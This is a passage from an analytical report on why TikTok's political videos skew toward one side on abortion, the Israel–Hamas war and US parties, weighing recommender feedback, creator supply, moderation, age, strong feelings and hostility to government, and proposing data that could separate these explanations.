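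This experiment's statistical tests treated each click as independent, but the roughly 250 people who used each list influenced one another through it. With only three lists per topic and condition, the p-values are too small, although extreme content gained on all four topics. The experiment also changed personalisation and the reward for likes at the same time, but in simulations personalisation did more than the reward to separate the two sides.

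Some older models of feedback don't involve a majority. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a single reader with an opinion between −1 and +1. A reader at +0.5 clicks on 75% of the agreeing articles and 25% of the opposing ones. The recommender system mostly shows whichever side has had the higher click rate, and every article pulls the reader's opinion slightly towards it. Opinions tend to become more extreme, but equally so on both sides. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) proves that if people come to like what a system shows them, a common type of system will keep strengthening its estimate of their tastes, even for rare kinds of content. These loops can make each user's feed more one-sided. But if everyone watches the same amount and stays on the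 same side, the loops can't give a side with 65.5% of users 96% of the views.

A platform could also enlarge a majority by trying to prevent filter bubbles. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, analysed a rule under which no user's mix of content may differ from the average mix by more than a set amount, Δ. In their example, a majority likes only one type of content and a minority likes only another. They proved that the platform earns the most engagement by giving the majority nothing but what it likes. As long as Δ is smaller than the majority's share of users, the minority's preferred content makes up only this much of its own feed:

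Δ / (majority's share of users)

With a 65% majority and a Δ of 0.2, minority users would see their own side 31% of the time and the majority's side 69%. The majority's content would make up 89% of the content across all feeds. Borgs and colleagues call this "tyranny of the majority". It happens because the platform loses less engagement by changing the minority's feeds than by changing the majority's, since the minority has fewer users.

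Their alternative requires each user to see every type of content at least γ times as often as the average user does. With the same 65–35 split and a γ of 0.5, majority users would see 17.5% minority content, minority users would see 32.5% majority content, and majority content would still make up 65% of the total. This rule would therefore leave the majority's share unchanged, whereas the other rule against filter bubbles would greatly enlarge it. Neither rule describes ordinary ranking by engagement, which in this model gives each group only what it likes. The lemma would help to explain TikTok's feeds only if TikTok had a rule that kept users close to the average, but the similarity check TikTok describes only stops neighbouring videos from being too alike.

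### From uploads to views

In Matsumoto and colleagues' samples, the uploads were already at least as lopsided as the views. Comparing uploads with views also shows how the sides differed in views per video. The last column below is this report's calculation from the numbers of videos in those samples, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Topic | Dominant side's share of videos | Dominant side's share of views | Average views of the smaller side's videos, relative to the dominant side's |
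|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 96.5% | 96.3% | 1.1 times (0.5–2.2) |
| Israel/Palestine | 88.2% | 80.9% | 1.8 times (1.2–2.7) |

The abortion samples contained only 16 pro-life videos by count and 15 by views, so a twofold advantage for either side could have gone unnoticed. On the war, the average pro-Israel video got more views than the average pro-Palestine one, and the average neutral video got even more. Neutral videos made up 10.2% of the videos but received 22.2% of the views, probably because many people were looking for news.

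So ranking added no visible skew in views per video, but it may have affected how many videos each side uploaded. Suppose a ranking halves the views of one side's videos. Creators who no longer find posting worthwhile stop, and those with the largest audiences remain. Average views per video could then end up equal on both sides, and the ranking's whole effect would appear only as fewer uploads from that side. The same pattern would appear if the ranking were neutral and fewer people on one side wanted to make videos.

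The order of events could help distinguish these cases. If low reach discouraged pro-life creators, views per pro-life video should have fallen before the number of pro-life uploads did. Matsumoto and colleagues can't check this with their weekly samples, which they weighted by views, but they could draw unweighted weekly samples from the same 1.2 million videos. They would need a period when the balance was still changing, since pro-choice videos already dominated when the abortion data began.

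### Strong feelings and young users

A count of opinions weights everyone equally, but passionate people probably post more. More of the people with uncompromising views on abortion were pro-choice. Matsumoto and colleagues estimated that 32.5% of TikTok's users wanted abortion legal in all cases and 8.2% wanted it illegal in all cases. If only these people had posted, at equal rates, 80% of the videos would have been pro-choice. To reach 96.5%, the pro-choice group would still have had to post about seven times as many videos per person as the other group.

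Another measure of strong feeling gives less support to this explanation. Pew found that 43% of adults strongly disapproved of the Court's ruling and 25% strongly approved. Adults with strong views were therefore split 63 to 37, which is no more lopsided than TikTok users' opinions on abortion in general. Among adults under 30, however, 55% strongly disapproved.

Among American adults as a whole, strong feeling about the war favoured the Israelis, unlike the videos. Courthouse News reported that in Pew's 2024 survey, 11% of Americans sympathised entirely with the Israeli people and 5% entirely with the Palestinian people. After the adjustment for TikTok's younger users, the two groups were almost equal, at 10.2% and 9.4%. Strong feeling could therefore explain the videos only if it was the feeling of young people. Pew Research Center's *Views of the Israel-Hamas war* notes that young adults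 were more likely to side entirely with the Palestinians and older adults entirely with the Israelis.

Matsumoto and colleagues' survey of what users remembered seeing gives the explanation some support. On both topics, people with firmer opinions were more likely to have seen videos about that topic. Pro-Palestine users' odds of having seen videos about the conflict were 2.3 times those of pro-Israel users. The two sides on abortion didn't differ significantly. If strong feeling produced the imbalance on abortion, it probably did so through what people posted rather than how much they watched.

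Age alone could explain why pro-Palestine videos outnumbered pro-Israel ones even though more users were pro-Israel. By this report's calculation from the Pew figures, the two groups of users would have had equal weight if each user under 30 had counted about one and a half times as much as each older user. Young people may well post and watch that much more. But age can't explain the size of the imbalance on either topic. Even if only people under 30 had used TikTok, and all had posted at the same rate, only about 70% of the war videos would have been pro-Palestine and 70–75% of the abortion videos pro-choice.

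The figures are closer when the comparison also accounts for party. Among Democrats under 30 who took a side on the war, 87% sided with the Palestinians, almost exactly the share among the videos. On abortion, the videos were slightly more one-sided than the opinions of liberal Democrats, 92% of whom wanted it to be legal in all or most cases. TikTok's political creators may have been a young and left-wing group, but nobody has surveyed them. The Republican lean found in the 2024 audit is also hard to reconcile with political creators being mostly young Democrats.

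### Creators and moderators

Differences in who makes political videos may explain part of the Republican lean. In the feeds from the 2024 audit, Ibrahim and colleagues identified 75 channels that mostly favoured the Republicans and 56 that mostly favoured the Democrats. Among the 50 largest on each side, the Republican channels had posted fewer videos but had higher median follower and like counts. Many of the leading Republican channels belonged to independent influencers, while politicians, talk shows and news outlets dominated the Democratic list. Popular Republican channels could produce a Republican lean even if the ranking favoured neither party. However, the researchers found these channels among the videos that TikTok had recommended to their accounts, so the list may reflect the ranking as much as the supply.

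Moderation could also make the surviving videos more lopsided than the original uploads. In Matsumoto and colleagues' abortion data, videos that had become private or unavailable made up 2.2% of the sample drawn by count but 11.4% of the sample drawn by views, so they had about five times as many views as the average video. Their stance is unknown, and their creators, rather than TikTok, may have removed them. The organisation behind the popular pro-life account that was almost entirely missing from the data says TikTok had previously removed the account and blocked it from advertising.

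But moderation would have had to be extremely one-sided to explain the abortion figures. If users had uploaded pro-choice and pro-life videos in proportion to their opinions, and TikTok had removed no pro-choice videos, it would have had to remove about 93% of the pro-life ones. The people who posted them would probably have noticed. TikTok's rules forbid many claims from one side of the vaccine debate, so moderation is a much more plausible cause there.

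### Hostility to whoever governs

The attacks on Democrats in the 2024 audit and the mostly left-leaning videos in January 2026 both went against the president's party at the time. Government decisions can anger people, and may disappoint even the government's own supporters. A ranking algorithm that promotes angry content could therefore favour the opposition, whichever party that is.

The explanation would account for the reversal without any change in TikTok's politics, but two audits are very little evidence of a pattern. They also used different methods, and the news and the supply of videos changed between them.

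The data that Ibrahim and Girmay collected in April 2026 only partly fit the explanation. Anti-Trump accounts drew stronger reactions, with more saves per view than pro-Trump accounts in about 85% of pairings, but they had no detectable advantage in reach. Twitter's ranked timeline also fits the explanation poorly, because it helped conservative parties both in government and in opposition.

Ibrahim and Girmay describe anti-Trump and pro-Palestine content as "oppositional", which suggests a broader version of the idea, that feeds might favour whoever is challenging those in power. This fits pro-Palestine videos, which opposed American policy, and pro-choice videos after June 2022, which opposed a Supreme Court ruling. But pro-choice videos already had most of the views in April 2022, when Roe v. Wade was still the law and pro-life activists were the challengers. It's also easy to find some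 authority that the dominant side opposes when power is defined this loosely.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these causes may operate together, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking favours the majority | Minority users get more majority videos than their own reactions would justify | TikTok's logs of what it showed each user and how they responded |
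| Strong feelings | The keener side posts and reacts more per person, and the skew fades as the issue cools | Opinion surveys linked to users' posting and viewing histories |
| Young users | Older users' feeds are more balanced or lean the other way | The same audit with accounts of different ages |
| Creators' choices | Uploads are lopsided even when both sides can expect equal reach | A survey of creators, including those who stopped posting |
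| Moderation | One side's videos disappear more often after upload | Samples of new uploads, checked repeatedly |
| Hostility to the government | The lean reverses when the government changes | The same audit before and after a change of government, or in several countries at once |

TikTok's logs would be the most useful of these. Researchers could use them to compare pro-choice and pro-life videos that similar users had watched for the same length of time, and see whether TikTok then showed one kind to more people.

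Researchers could repeat the count of abortion videos without access to the logs. Opinion on abortion has hardly changed since the first count. In Pew's polls, 61% of Americans wanted it to be legal in all or most cases in March 2022, and ABC News' *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (2026) reports 63% for 2024 and 60% for the latest survey. If the pro-choice share of videos has fallen far below 96.5% since 2022, a change in public opinion can't be the reason. Such a fall would fit the idea that strong feelings after the ruling produced the imbalance, especially if fewer people were posting about abortion.
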